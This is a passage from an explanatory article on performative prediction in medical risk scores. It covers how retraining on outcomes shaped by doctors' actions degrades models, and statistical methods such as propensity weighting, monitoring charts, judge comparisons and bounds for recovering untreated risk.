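Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) gave the general theory of this process in an earlier paper, also called *Performative Prediction*. Machine learning normally assumes that cases come from one fixed distribution, or pattern of features and outcomes. They instead let the distribution depend on the model in use and write it as *D*(θ), where θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. For the second hospital, *D*(0.5) is a population in which 10% have the bad outcome, and *D*(0.1) is one in which 50% do.

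A loss function ℓ(*z*; θ) measures how badly model θ predicts a case *z*, for example by the squared difference between the score and the outcome. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the cases that arise when people act on it:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(*z*; θ) over cases *z* from *D*(θ).

"Risk" here means prediction error, not danger to a patient. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model predicts better on the data that results from using it. Retraining a stable model on that data produces the same model, so the first hospital's score stops changing at 0.36.

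Neither stability nor optimality implies the other, though the two are easy to confuse. To check for stability, you keep the data from *D*(θ) and look for a better model, but to find the optimum, you have to change the model and the data together. As *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out, this means that anyone who has used a model can test whether it is stable, while showing that it is optimal requires knowing what would have happened under every other model.

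Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

The three constants describe how strongly the world responds to the model and how strongly the best model responds to the world.

| Constant | What it measures | First hospital, with squared error |
|---|---|---|
| ε, sensitivity | How far the data shift when the parameters change by one unit | 0.4 |
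| γ, strong convexity | How steeply the loss curves upward on either side of its minimum | 2 |
| β, smoothness | The most that the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters change by one unit | 2 |

The earth mover's distance measures the shift in the data. If each distribution is a pile of earth, this distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, counting both how much earth moves and how far. A large γ means that new data can't move the best model much. A large β means that a small shift in the data can change the slope of the loss a lot and move the best model a long way.

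Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. This factor is 0.4 for the first hospital, which matches the table, where the score starts 0.14 above its final value, falls to 0.06 below it, then rises to 0.02 above it. The second hospital has no finite ε, because raising the score from 0.30 to 0.31 changes the risk by 40 points. The theorem therefore does not apply to the second hospital, which has no stable score.

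The condition can't be relaxed in general, because Perdomo and colleagues showed that retraining may never settle if any one of the assumptions fails. In their simulation on real credit data, loan applicants altered features such as their number of open credit lines to look safer. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants responded weakly but failed to settle when they responded strongly. These alterations didn't change the applicants' chance of repaying, so the simulation is closer to gaming a test than to treating a patient, which can change the outcome itself. A hospital would also struggle to check the condition in advance, because ε depends on how doctors will react to scores they haven't seen yet.

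### Accurate about its own effect

A stable score correctly predicts what will happen once people have acted on it. Sometimes the user wants that prediction. A driver who asks how long a route will take wants the time after other drivers have seen the same prediction and chosen their routes. But a doctor deciding whether to treat someone needs to know the patient's risk without treatment, which a stable score doesn't provide.

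The first hospital shows what the difference can cost:

| Score | Share of patients treated | Resulting risk | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 (stable) | 36% | 36% | 0.230 |
| 0.39 (performatively optimal) | 39% | 34% | 0.228 |
| 0.50 (untreated risk) | 50% | 30% | 0.250 |
| 1.00 | 100% | 10% | 0.900 |

If the hospital had kept its original score of 0.50, 30 in 100 patients would have had the bad outcome. Retraining raises this to 36, even though the retrained score has a smaller error. A score of 1.00 would be very inaccurate but would prevent the most harm. Treating everyone may be too expensive or have bad side effects, but prediction error doesn't measure the treatment's cost or side effects.

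Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues make the same criticism of stability, using the same untreated and treated risks. A stable score leads to milder treatment than the untreated risk justifies, however cheap the treatment is. Liley and colleagues define the goal as the fewest bad outcomes within a fixed budget for interventions and give a counterexample in which retraining settles without reaching that goal.

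The performatively optimal score has a different problem, which is that it is deliberately wrong. It is 0.39 when the resulting risk is only 0.34. Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, explain why by splitting the expected squared error into two parts:

expected squared error = (score − risk)² + risk × (1 − risk).

The second part is the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows the risk exactly. It is largest at a risk of 50% and disappears at 0% and 100%. A weather forecaster can't reduce it. But when people act on the score, slightly overstating the risk leads to more treatment, which lowers the actual risk and makes outcomes easier to predict. In this case the gain in predictability outweighs the error in the score.

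Here the incentive happens to help patients slightly. Tsoy and colleagues found that when a prediction is self-fulfilling, the incentive pushes outcomes toward the extremes, and a certain death reduces uncertainty as much as a certain recovery. They conclude that minimizing performative risk can have larger side effects than methods that ignore the response.

The framework also leaves out the comparison a hospital would care about most, between using a model and using none. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) notes that Perdomo and colleagues never consider the case in which nobody uses a model, so their theory can't define the effect of introducing one. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes predictors that shape events and whose predictions are still computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes,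 meaning that no efficient test could tell the two apart. It then asks whether such predictors are valuable. The first hospital's stable score suggests that they need not be, since it passes every calibration check while more patients fall ill.

### When a better method gives a worse model

Liley and colleagues studied the same process for risk scores. They assumed that a higher score leads to more intervention and that more intervention lowers the risk. Each kind of patient then has exactly one score that matches the risk after people act on it. Retraining reaches that score if the risk falls only gently as the score rises. If the risk near that point falls by a percentage point or more for each point added to the score, retraining never reaches it unless it starts there, and the score tends toward alternating endlessly between two values. They assumed every refit was perfect, so a larger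 sample or a better algorithm would not stop the alternation.

A better algorithm can make things worse. Liley and colleagues show this in a simulation of patients with two risk factors, one of which doctors can change. The first method, a crude one, divides patients into two groups by whether their risk factors add up to more than zero and gives everyone in a group the same score. In one simulated set of 100 patients, the scores were 73% and 20%. The second is logistic regression, a standard technique that here had exactly the right form for describing the untreated risk.

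When no one acted on the scores, the crude method was off by 12.4 percentage points on average and logistic regression by 5.6. The simulated doctors then used the crude scores to lower the changeable risk factor in high-scoring patients and let it rise in low-scoring ones, as a hospital might when it shifts limited resources toward the high-scoring patients. Logistic regression fitted to the resulting records was off by 19.7 points from the risk patients now faced and by 21.5 points from their untreated risk.

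This happened because the doctors' response had created a sudden drop in risk at the dividing line. In this simulation, a patient just below the line ended up with a risk of about 86%, and a patient just above it about 20%. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth curve that rises or falls throughout, so it can't follow a risk that climbs, drops suddenly and climbs again.

Someone who saw only the errors of 12.4 and 19.7 points would probably blame logistic regression and go back to the crude method. Liley and colleagues therefore advise fitting both methods to records from the same period, which would show whether the new method or the earlier interventions caused the decline in accuracy.

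A good first model can also make the first refit worse. In the 2022 preprint of their paper, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that a more accurate score initially prevents more harm, which widens the gap between the recorded outcomes and the risk patients would have faced without treatment. The next model then learns from more misleading records than it would if the first score had been useless and doctors had ignored it.

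Refitting is harmless when nobody acts on the predictions. Liley and colleagues give the example of EuroSCORE II, which predicts the risk of death from heart surgery. Doctors can use it just to tell patients what to expect, without recommending for or against an operation. But one hospital may use the score to inform patients while another uses it to select them for surgery.

They also worked out an alternative that keeps the old score in use alongside the new one. Doctors treat patients according to the old score, use the new score to estimate the remaining risk, and then treat again according to that. Each score keeps its original meaning, but the interventions pile up with every update, their cost has no upper limit, and in some of the examples the scores became chaotic. In another project, members of the same group used the higher of the old score and the refitted one. That would have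 protected the women in the pre-eclampsia example, whose score would have stayed at 60%. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues warn that this approach doesn't work in general. One drawback is that such a score could never fall, even if the untreated risk did.

How often medical scores are refitted depends partly on regulators. When these papers appeared, the European Union treated every update as a new product requiring its own approval, while the FDA had proposed in 2019 to let developers update a model throughout its life if they monitored its performance. Liley and colleagues call the FDA's approach potentially seriously flawed because of naive updating. The European approach has a drawback too, because a score that isn't updated becomes less accurate as patients change.

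### Three simulated hospitals

In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023) used real records from 130,000 intensive care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston to simulate clinicians acting on a model's predictions. The models predicted death or acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, in the first five days after admission. The researchers varied how often clinicians acted on the predictions and how well the interventions worked, then trained or retrained models on the results.

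| What the simulated hospital does | What gets worse | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a mortality model, then retrains it once | Its specificity | 9% to 39% |
| Uses a kidney injury model, then builds a mortality model | The mortality model's specificity | 8% to 15% |
| Uses both models at the same time | The effective accuracy of each | 1% to 28% |

Vaid and colleagues kept sensitivity at 90% in the first two cases, so the models still flagged nine in ten of the patients who died, and the damage appeared as more false alarms. If 100 of 1,000 patients would die, a model with 80% specificity raises 180 false alarms among the 900 survivors. At 60% specificity, it raises 360.

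The second case is the most troubling because the hospital built a new model for a different outcome, which doesn't look like retraining, and used records it had no obvious reason to distrust. The likely explanation is that many patients at high risk of kidney injury are also at high risk of death, so treating them after a kidney warning changed who died. To avoid naive updating, a hospital would therefore have to track every model that influenced its patients' care, not just the one it plans to replace.

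ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that the newly trained models did worse than the original in every scenario. Vaid and colleagues concluded that no method of updating models works everywhere, and they urged hospitals to record when a prediction influences care.

The ranges in the table are wide because the simulation varied how often clinicians complied and how well the interventions worked. A real hospital rarely knows either in advance, so the simulation can't predict how much a particular hospital's model will degrade. It does show that a single retraining can seriously degrade a model, using real patients' features and without extreme assumptions about the algorithm.

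Retraining does help when data change over time for reasons unrelated to the model. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026) took a model trained on emergency department records from 2016 and 2017 and tested it on records from the following six years. Without retraining, its average AUC was 0.875, and retraining every six months raised this to 0.893. The model made predictions about past patients, so it could not have affected who was admitted, and retraining helped because all the changes came from outside the model.

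### Changing people and learning from them

Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, show why more data often fails to solve the problem, even for a large hospital. They derive generalization bounds, which are guaranteed limits on how much worse a model can do on the whole population than on the sample that trained it. In ordinary learning theory, the bound shrinks toward zero as the sample grows.

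If people respond to the predictions, the bound has another term that grows with the share of people in the sample who respond. This term shrinks only if that share does. A hospital that collects ten times as many records does not reduce this term if its doctors still treat the same proportion of patients because of the model. Repeated retraining can enlarge the term, and if the response is strong enough, the term grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

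Rodemann and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. They illustrate it with German employment records. Job centers want to predict who will stay unemployed so that they can offer those people training, but training that works makes the prediction false. Of 60,147 sampled people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 (3%) had at least one changed feature two weeks later. The bound on the gap between population error and sample error was about 0.30. For comparison, always predicting 50% gives an error of about 0.69. Sampling contributed only 0.01 of the bound, and the people whose features had changed contributed the other 0.29.

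Those numbers describe a worst case. Rodemann and colleagues had no record of actual predictions, so they treated the observed changes as if predictions had caused them. The figure of 0.30 also assumes that only people in the sample respond to the predictions. An employment office that trains a model in Bavaria and then uses it across Germany would change outcomes outside the sample too. Rodemann and colleagues derive separate bounds for that case, which hold even if people in the sample make the predictions come true and people outside it make them fail. The office would probably see less error than those bounds permit, but the bounds are all it is guaranteed. In a second exercise, with simulated job training, that guarantee became weaker as the office gave training to more people.

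They advise keeping the first model, which was fitted before anyone acted on it, and using the later records only to estimate how many people respond. The first model has the strongest guarantee of any in the sequence. This advice makes sense if only the model is changing the data, but it would be poor advice for ASPRE, which needs updating because the population of pregnant women is changing too.

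Partially performative prediction is a newer framework that allows for both causes of change. The stable and optimal models now shift over time, and the theory examines when repeated retraining can keep up with them. For example, suppose the untreated risk at the first hospital rises from 50% to 60% because it now admits sicker patients, and treatment still removes 40 points. Retraining moves the stable score from 0.36 to 0.43. The score follows the change, but it rises by only 7 points instead of 10 and is still far below the untreated risk.

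So neither keeping the old score nor refitting it works when patients change and doctors act on the score. The old score doesn't reflect the change in patients, and a refitted score understates untreated risk because it includes the effect of treatment. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues proved in the 2022 preprint that, under either policy, the harm from inaccurate scores grows at least in proportion to the number of patients. Their proof assumes that a score does more good the closer it is to the untreated risk.

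They also argue that outcomes collected while a score is in use can't by themselves reveal the untreated risk, so they propose that hospitals withhold the score from some patients. They accept that records of who received which treatment could help, but doubt that such records capture enough, since even a doctor who writes down every decision may not know how much the score influenced each one.

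## How much can be recovered from existing records?

Doctors rarely treat every patient a system flags, and the patients they leave untreated show what happens without treatment. Doctors don't choose these patients at random, so a hospital can't just count how many had a bad outcome. Statisticians have to correct for how doctors chose, and every correction relies on an assumption that the records can't fully confirm.

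### Letting untreated patients stand in for treated ones

Suppose a system flags 200 patients, half with severe illness and half with mild. Without treatment, 60% of the severe patients and 20% of the mild ones would have a bad outcome, so the untreated risk of the whole group is 40%. Doctors treat 90% of the severe patients and 50% of the mild ones, none of whom would have been treated without the warning.

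| | Severe | Mild | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Left untreated | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Bad outcomes among the untreated | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| Weight of each untreated patient | 10 | 2 | |
| Bad outcomes after weighting | 60 | 20 | 80 |

Of the 60 untreated patients, 16 (27%) had a bad outcome. That figure is too low because most untreated patients had mild illness.

Inverse propensity weighting corrects the mix. The propensity is the probability that a case with given features receives the intervention, which is 90% for severe patients here. A severe patient therefore has a 10% chance of going untreated, so each one who does counts as 1/0.1, or 10 patients. Each untreated mild patient counts as 1/0.5, or 2. In general,

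estimated untreated risk = (1/*n*) × sum of [outcome / (1 − propensity)] over the untreated cases,

where *n* is the number of flagged cases and the outcome is 1 if the bad event happened and 0 if not. The weighted total is 80 bad outcomes among 200 patients, which gives the true 40%.

Another method is to estimate the risk for each kind of patient from the untreated ones, then apply those estimates to everyone. With two groups this also gives 40%. Real records contain dozens of features, so analysts need a statistical model of either the propensities or the risks, and either model may be wrong. A doubly robust estimator uses both models and gives the right answer if at least one is right. It starts from the predicted risks, then adds the weighted errors of those predictions among the untreated.

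For example, suppose an analyst wrongly predicts a risk of 30% for everyone. The untreated severe patients had 3 more bad outcomes than predicted, which counts as 30 after weighting. The untreated mild patients had 5 fewer, which counts as −10. The correction is therefore 20 bad outcomes per 200 patients, or 10 percentage points, raising the estimate from 30% to 40%. Double robustness protects against a badly built model, but it can't make up for unrecorded information. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) uses an estimator of this kind to evaluate predictions when outcomes are selectively recorded and the population has also changed.

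### Hidden severity and missing patients

In a seminar on the subject, van Geloven (2024), in *Prediction under interventions*, listed the assumptions that these methods need:

| Assumption | What it means here |
|---|---|
| Conditional exchangeability | Among patients with the same recorded features, doctors' choice of whom to treat is unrelated to what would happen without treatment |
| Positivity | Every kind of patient has some chance of going untreated |
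| Consistency | An untreated patient's recorded outcome is the one that "no treatment" would produce |

Consistency sounds trivial, but it fails if nurses watch a flagged patient more closely and the records still list that patient as untreated.

Exchangeability fails when doctors base treatment on signs of risk that they don't record. Suppose that half of the severe patients look gray and sweaty, and that their untreated risk is 80%, compared with 40% for the other severe patients. Doctors treat all 50 who look bad and 40 of the others. The records still show that 90 of 100 severe patients were treated, but the 10 untreated patients all come from the lower-risk half, and only 4 of them have a bad outcome. Weighting therefore gives an estimate of 40 bad outcomes among severe patients if none were treated, instead of 60, and an overall untreated risk of 30% instead of 40%. The mistake can't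 be detected from the records, and data on ten times as many patients would give the same wrong estimate with a smaller margin of error.

Positivity fails when a warning is so persuasive that doctors treat every severe patient. The weight would then be 1/0, and there are no untreated outcomes for the severe half of the group. The problem is nearly as bad when doctors treat almost all of them. If they treat 99 of the 100 severe patients, the untreated one counts as 100 people, so the estimated risk for the whole group is 60% if that patient has a bad outcome and 10% if not.

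This problem gets worse as the adviser becomes more accurate, because doctors have more reason to treat the patients it flags and leave the others alone, which moves propensities toward 0 and 1. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about positivity. To find 10 untreated severe patients, a hospital needs 20 severe patients if doctors treat half of them, 100 if they treat 90%, and 1,000 if they treat 99%. Exchangeability also becomes less believable, because doctors need a stronger reason to override a warning they trust.

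*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* explains why standard corrections for missing outcomes often fail even when the records include everything the decision-makers saw. If every loan officer refuses a certain kind of applicant, for example, there are no outcomes for those applicants to give extra weight to. The paper proposes using the experts' consistency to fill in some of the missing data. That can be sensible when experts have good reasons to agree, but a model trained this way can't reveal a mistake they all make.

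### Prediction under interventions

Researchers can use the same methods to build a model that predicts a patient's risk without treatment. Doctors often read an ordinary risk score as if it were this prediction. Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021), in *Treatment Drop-in*, explain that this is a mistake when patients in the original data started treatment after the prediction but before the outcome. QRISK3, which British doctors use when deciding whether to prescribe statins, has this problem. It predicts the risk of heart disease and stroke over ten years, but its developers ignored statins that people started during those years, so a person may have a low score because similar people later took statins.

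Prediction under interventions instead estimates

E[*Y*ᵃ | *X*],

the average outcome among people with features *X* if all of them followed treatment plan *a*. The plan has to be specific. "Not taking statins" could mean not starting today or not taking them for ten years, and the two risks may differ considerably.

van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Risk Assessment*, show that common shortcuts don't produce such predictions. One shortcut is to include treatment as an input and switch it on or off. PREDICT, a New Zealand model based on more than 400,000 people, gives a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication a 15% risk of cardiovascular disease within five years. If someone changes only the medication entry to "no", the risk falls to 11%. It would be dangerous to conclude that she should stop taking it. People on the medication are more likely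 to have had high blood pressure for years, and the model has no input for that history.

Building the model only from people who don't take the medication would again give about 11%, because those people are healthier. Developers often restrict their data by treatment status. In a review of 58 studies that predicted death with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood, every study included only patients who were already on it. Eleven of those studies said their main aim was to help decide who should start ECMO, but they had no outcomes for patients whom doctors had turned down.

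One better method takes the treatment's effect from randomized trials and uses it to adjust a model built from ordinary records. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 12% of a group had heart disease within ten years, half of the group took statins throughout, and trials show that statins cut the risk by 40%. If those who took statins were otherwise like the rest, then

untreated risk × (1 − 0.5 × 0.4) = 12%,

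so the untreated risk is 15%. The trial removes confounding from the estimate of the effect, but the analyst has to assume that the drug works equally well outside the trial.

### Checking a prediction about an unobserved world

A model of untreated risk still needs testing, and the test data also contain treated patients. *Prediction Under Interventions* (Keogh and Van Geloven, 2024) reports that none of 13 studies in an earlier review had assessed how well such predictions performed. The paper's method stops following patients in the records once they depart from the treatment plan being studied, then gives extra weight to similar patients who keep to it. If 60 of 100 similar untreated patients begin treatment after a year, the other 40 each count as 2.5 patients from then on. The analyst recalculates the weights as patients' conditions change, and uses the weighted outcomes to calculate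 calibration and discrimination.

In simulations where its assumptions held, this method gave the right results. Selecting only the patients who stayed untreated made a well-calibrated model look miscalibrated and overstated its ability to rank patients. When Keogh and Van Geloven deliberately broke the assumptions, the method's estimates were also biased, but in 58 of 64 comparisons they were less biased than those from selecting only untreated patients. The method therefore seems worth using even when its assumptions are only roughly true.

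They also applied it to 43,190 people who joined the US waiting list for a liver transplant between 2014 and 2019. The models predicted death, or removal from the list because of worsening health, within three years. The average predicted risk was 54.1% without a transplant and 11.7% with one, both close to the weighted outcomes. The models ranked patients fairly well by their risk without a transplant, with a concordance index of 0.75 (a measure similar to the AUC that also accounts for how soon events happen). They ranked patients much less well by their risk with a transplant, with an index of only 0.56.

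None of this confirms the predictions as directly as a rainy day confirms a forecast of rain. *Making predictions under interventions*, a case study using the PREDICT data, calls validation an outstanding challenge because it relies on assumptions that nobody can verify. Different methods gave different results in that study, which recommends comparing several. Agreement between them is reassuring if they rely on different assumptions, but less so if they all lack the same unrecorded feature.

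### What untreated patients can show without weights

Some measures of accuracy don't need weights. Suppose the system in the example with 200 flagged patients had given the severe patients a score of 60% and the mild ones 20%, both of which are correct.

| Measure | All 200 patients, if nobody were treated | The 60 untreated patients |
|---|---|---|
| Event rate at a score of 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Event rate at a score of 20% | 20% | 20% |
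| Overall event rate | 40% | 27% |
| Average squared error | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| AUC | 0.71 | 0.64 |

The untreated patients give correct event rates at each score because doctors' decisions changed only how many patients with each score remained. The other measures are wrong because they depend on the mix of patients. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues call the first kind of measure conditional and the second marginal in *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (2024), the published version of their 2022 preprint. They proved that a hospital can monitor conditional measures using only untreated patients if either of two conditions holds.

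One condition for checking a risk score's calibration from existing records is that, among patients with the same score, treatment is unrelated to untreated risk (conditional exchangeability given the score). This can hold however much doctors rely on the score, and even if their trust in it changes over time. If doctors also consider another feature, such as age, the hospital can check calibration separately for each age group.

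Precision, the event rate among flagged patients, is also a conditional measure, but in this example estimating it from the untreated patients gives 27% instead of 40%. Doctors chose which flagged patients to treat based on severity, so the condition holds within each severity group but not for flagged patients as a whole.

The other condition is time-constant selection bias, which allows doctors to use unrecorded information as long as the resulting error stays the same over time. Suppose patients with a score of 60% have a 60% risk if untreated, but those whom doctors leave untreated have a risk of 50%. If the second figure later falls to 35%, the hospital can infer that the true risk has also fallen by 15 points, even though it does not know that the risk went from 60% to 45%. The hospital can therefore tell that a model has deteriorated, but not whether it was accurate at the start.

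*Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model*, an earlier simulation study, calculated the ratio of observed to expected events in 15 scenarios where the correct value was about 1. Ignoring treatment gave ratios as low as 0.49. Leaving out treated patients gave ratios between 1.00 and 1.01 in twelve scenarios, but 0.90, 0.70 and 0.39 in the other three. At 0.39, a sound model appears to predict more than twice as many events as occur.

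### How trust delays an alarm

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues built their monitoring method on a CUSUM chart, a tool from factory quality control. The chart adds up the differences between expected and actual outcomes and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. Small errors in both directions cancel out, while a persistent error accumulates.

Feng and colleagues simulated a model whose calibration deteriorated most among patients with high scores, and varied how much doctors trusted it. With low trust, doctors treated about half of all patients, whatever their score. With medium trust, they treated 80% of patients with a score of 80%. With high trust, they left only about one in 4,000 such patients untreated. Greater trust generally delayed the alarm about the deterioration. When trust was high, a chart that used inverse propensity weights never detected the change, even though the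 researchers had given it the true propensities, which a real hospital would have to estimate.

When calibration deteriorated at both ends of the scale, trust did little harm because doctors still left low-scoring patients untreated, and the error showed up among those patients. Monitoring untreated patients is therefore weakest at detecting errors that affect only the patients everyone treats, such as false alarms at the highest scores.

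Feng and colleagues also tested what happens when selection bias changes. Doctors who suspect that a model has deteriorated may rely more on their own unrecorded impressions, which can mask the deterioration. In the worst case, when the model and the doctors' behavior changed at the same moment, the chance of detecting the problem fell by 30%. The researchers consider this case unlikely because doctors would have to know exactly when the model had deteriorated. But doctors who noticed a little later would still delay the alarm somewhat.

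A test on real records used data on 2,434 patients from the University of California, San Francisco. A model was trained on operations from January 2018 to May 2019 to predict nausea and vomiting after anesthesia, and monitoring of it was simulated from December 2019. The monitoring chart raised an alarm in late 2020. By then the pandemic had changed which patients were having surgery and affected many people's health, and the anesthesia department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs. The alarm couldn't show which of these changes was responsible.

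A continually retrained version raised no alarm during monitoring from October 2020, and its AUC rose from 0.54 to 0.59. Even the higher figure is poor, so this result mainly shows that a model can stay calibrated without being very informative. The analysis also assumed conditional exchangeability, and nobody could check whether anesthetists had acted on information missing from the records.

The choice of measure also affects how well a chart detects problems. In simulations of a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues compared charts for precision with charts that checked whether the predictions were too extreme. The second kind needs no inverse weights and was consistently the best at detecting problems among the methods that corrected for treatment. But its alarms are harder to interpret, because they may come from a small group of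 patients or from an error that was there from the start.

### Lenient and strict judges

Weighting fails when decision-makers use unrecorded information, but comparing decision-makers who differ can sometimes solve this problem. Suppose a court assigns defendants to judges in rotation, so that each judge sees similar cases. Out of every 100 defendants, a lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 miss trial, and a strict judge releases 70, of whom 12 miss trial.

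To test a risk score, an analyst uses it to pick the 20 riskiest of the 90 people whom the lenient judge released. Suppose 9 of those 20 missed trial. If the court had jailed them too, 70 people would have been free, and 9 of those 70 would have missed trial, compared with the strict judge's 12. The score would then have done better than the strict judge while jailing the same number of people, and the analyst would have used only recorded outcomes to show it.

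Lakkaraju and colleagues introduced this technique, called contraction, in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Kleinberg and colleagues used comparisons between judges to study bail decisions in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). The comparison remains valid however much unrecorded information the strict judge used, because the two judges' defendants were alike before either judge made a decision.

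Contraction can't show what would happen if a court released more people than its most lenient judge does. It also tests the lenient judge and the score together, since the 10 people that judge jailed stay in jail. The result applies to the score alone only if the score would have jailed the same 10. Contraction uses only the lenient judge's cases, so the sample may be small.

Without an assumption about the last 10 defendants, releasing all 100 could lead to anywhere from 18 to 28 missed trials. An analyst could extend the trend to get a single estimate. Between 70 and 90 releases, each additional 10 people released added 3 missed trials, so if that continued, releasing all 100 would lead to 21. But the trend may not hold, because the last 10 may be the most dangerous defendants.

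A hospital could make similar comparisons if some doctors on a rota act on warnings more often than others. The assumptions are harder to defend, because doctors who act on more warnings may also give different care in other ways. Methods for both settings are still improving. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes work by Ben-Michael and colleagues that replaces rules of thumb for selective labels with more rigorous estimates and applies them to real criminal justice decisions.

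### Just below and just above the threshold

Many systems issue an alert only when a score passes a threshold, which can create a useful comparison by accident. Suppose an alert appears at a score of 50%, and doctors see the alert but not the score. Patients who score 49% and 51% are nearly identical, but only those at 51% trigger the alert. If 50% of patients just below the threshold have a bad outcome and 30% of those just above it do, the alert has probably lowered the risk by 20 percentage points.

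A regression discontinuity design estimates an alert's effect by comparing patients whose risk scores fall just above the alert threshold with those just below it. Patients just below the threshold received usual care, so their outcomes also show the risk without an alert near that score. The comparison can still be valid if doctors know things the records omit, as long as those things don't change abruptly at the threshold.

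The comparison fails if something else changes at the same score, such as the number of nurses assigned to a patient, or if staff repeat a measurement to move a patient's score past the threshold. It also needs many patients near the threshold. With 100 patients on each side, the margin of error around the 20-point difference would be about 13 points either way.

The result's biggest limitation is that it applies only near the threshold. It provides little information about patients with a score of 90%, who may be the ones the hospital most wants to know about. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang explain in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) that applying the result to a very different model requires the stronger assumption that the prediction and the person's features affect the outcome separately. The alert would then have to lower everyone's risk by the same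 number of points. That can be unrealistic, as in the radiotherapy example, where only patients with fast-growing tumors benefited.

### Learning a prediction's effect from logs

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also asked when records can show how a prediction itself affects an outcome. A hospital that wants to replace its score needs to know this to judge how patients would fare under the new one. The answer depends on whether the hospital saved the old predictions, but even those are often not enough.

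Suppose severity *x* runs from 0 to 1, and

risk = 0.8*x* − 0.4 × score.

If the score always equals severity, *x*, the records show a risk of 0.4*x*. This could be because severity raises risk by 0.8*x* and acting on the score lowers it by 0.4*x*, or because severity raises risk by only 0.4*x* and nobody acts on the score. If a new score were 20 points higher for everyone, risk would fall by 8 points in the first case and stay the same in the second. More records of the same kind can't distinguish the two cases, because severity and score always move together.

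Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found three situations in which they can be separated:

| Situation | Why it helps | What else it requires |
|---|---|---|
| The predictions contain random variation | Similar people receive different predictions | The old system must sometimes have given the predictions that the new one would give |
| The prediction formula is more complex than the direct effect of the features | Any extra complexity in the outcomes must come from the predictions | Separate effects, and knowledge of how simple the direct effect is |
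| The predictions come in a few categories | They jump where the features change smoothly | Separate effects |

In the second situation, the score might be *x*² while severity itself has a linear effect on risk. The risk would then be 0.8*x* − 0.4*x*², and an analyst could attribute the squared term to the score. But if the effect of severity were itself curved, an analyst who assumed it was linear would mistake that curve for an effect of the score.

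Tests of these ideas used US census data with simulated effects of predictions on income. When none of the three situations applied, a model that used the old predictions as an input did worse than one that ignored them. In each of the three situations, using the old predictions removed the extra error that came from switching to a new model, and even slight random variation was enough for this to work.

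Random variation requires the weakest assumptions, but institutions may be unwilling or not allowed to use it. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that random credit predictions would mean random interest rates, which regulations currently prohibit.

### Giving a range instead of a number

When none of these assumptions is safe, an analyst can still work out which answers the records rule out. In the example with 200 flagged patients, suppose doctors treat every severe patient. The 100 mild patients have an untreated risk of 20%, estimated from the ones doctors left untreated. The severe patients' untreated risk could be anything from 0 to 100%, so the untreated risk for the whole group is between 10% and 60%.

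The modest assumption that the treatment never makes anyone worse can narrow the range. If 15% of the treated severe patients had a bad outcome, then at least 15% of them would have had one without treatment. This raises the lower limit for the whole group from 10% to 17.5%.

Whether such a wide range is useful depends on the decision. If a treatment is cheap enough to be worthwhile for any group with a risk above 5%, the hospital should keep treating flagged patients. If it is worthwhile only above 30%, the hospital can't tell from the records whether to continue.

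Several papers extend this approach. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) studies the best possible combinations of accuracy and fairness. For some error measures, it gives ranges when a judge has seen more than the records contain, and exact answers under assumptions like exchangeability and positivity. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (2026) estimates an upper limit on how much selection reduces a medical model's accuracy. In experiments, the method performed well even when the researchers could observe only one of the factors behind the selection, and it improved with more information.

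Expert opinion can also narrow a range, but relying on it is risky. After a cardiac arrest, doctors may withdraw life support from a patient whom they expect never to recover, so nobody learns whether the patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) evaluates models against actual outcomes where they are known and uses experts' guesses for the other patients. The guesses are better than nothing, but they come from the same kind of judgment that led doctors to withdraw life support, so a model whose predictions match them may be repeating the profession's mistakes.

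*Hidden Tails* (2026) calculates ranges for the average loss among the worst-affected cases, which a few missing outcomes can change a great deal. It also works out which additional outcomes would narrow the range most for their cost. In the example, following up more mild patients would barely narrow it, because nearly all the uncertainty concerns the severe ones. Treatment has already changed the severe patients' outcomes, so the hospital can learn more only if some future patients don't receive the treatment.

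## How does withholding the advice from a few cases recover the missing outcomes?

When nobody acts on a warning, the outcome shows what happens without an intervention. If the warnings left unanswered are chosen at random, these cases also represent the ones people did act on, because nothing a doctor or loan officer noticed could have influenced the choice. Untreated patients in ordinary records may not represent the treated ones, because doctors chose whom to treat.

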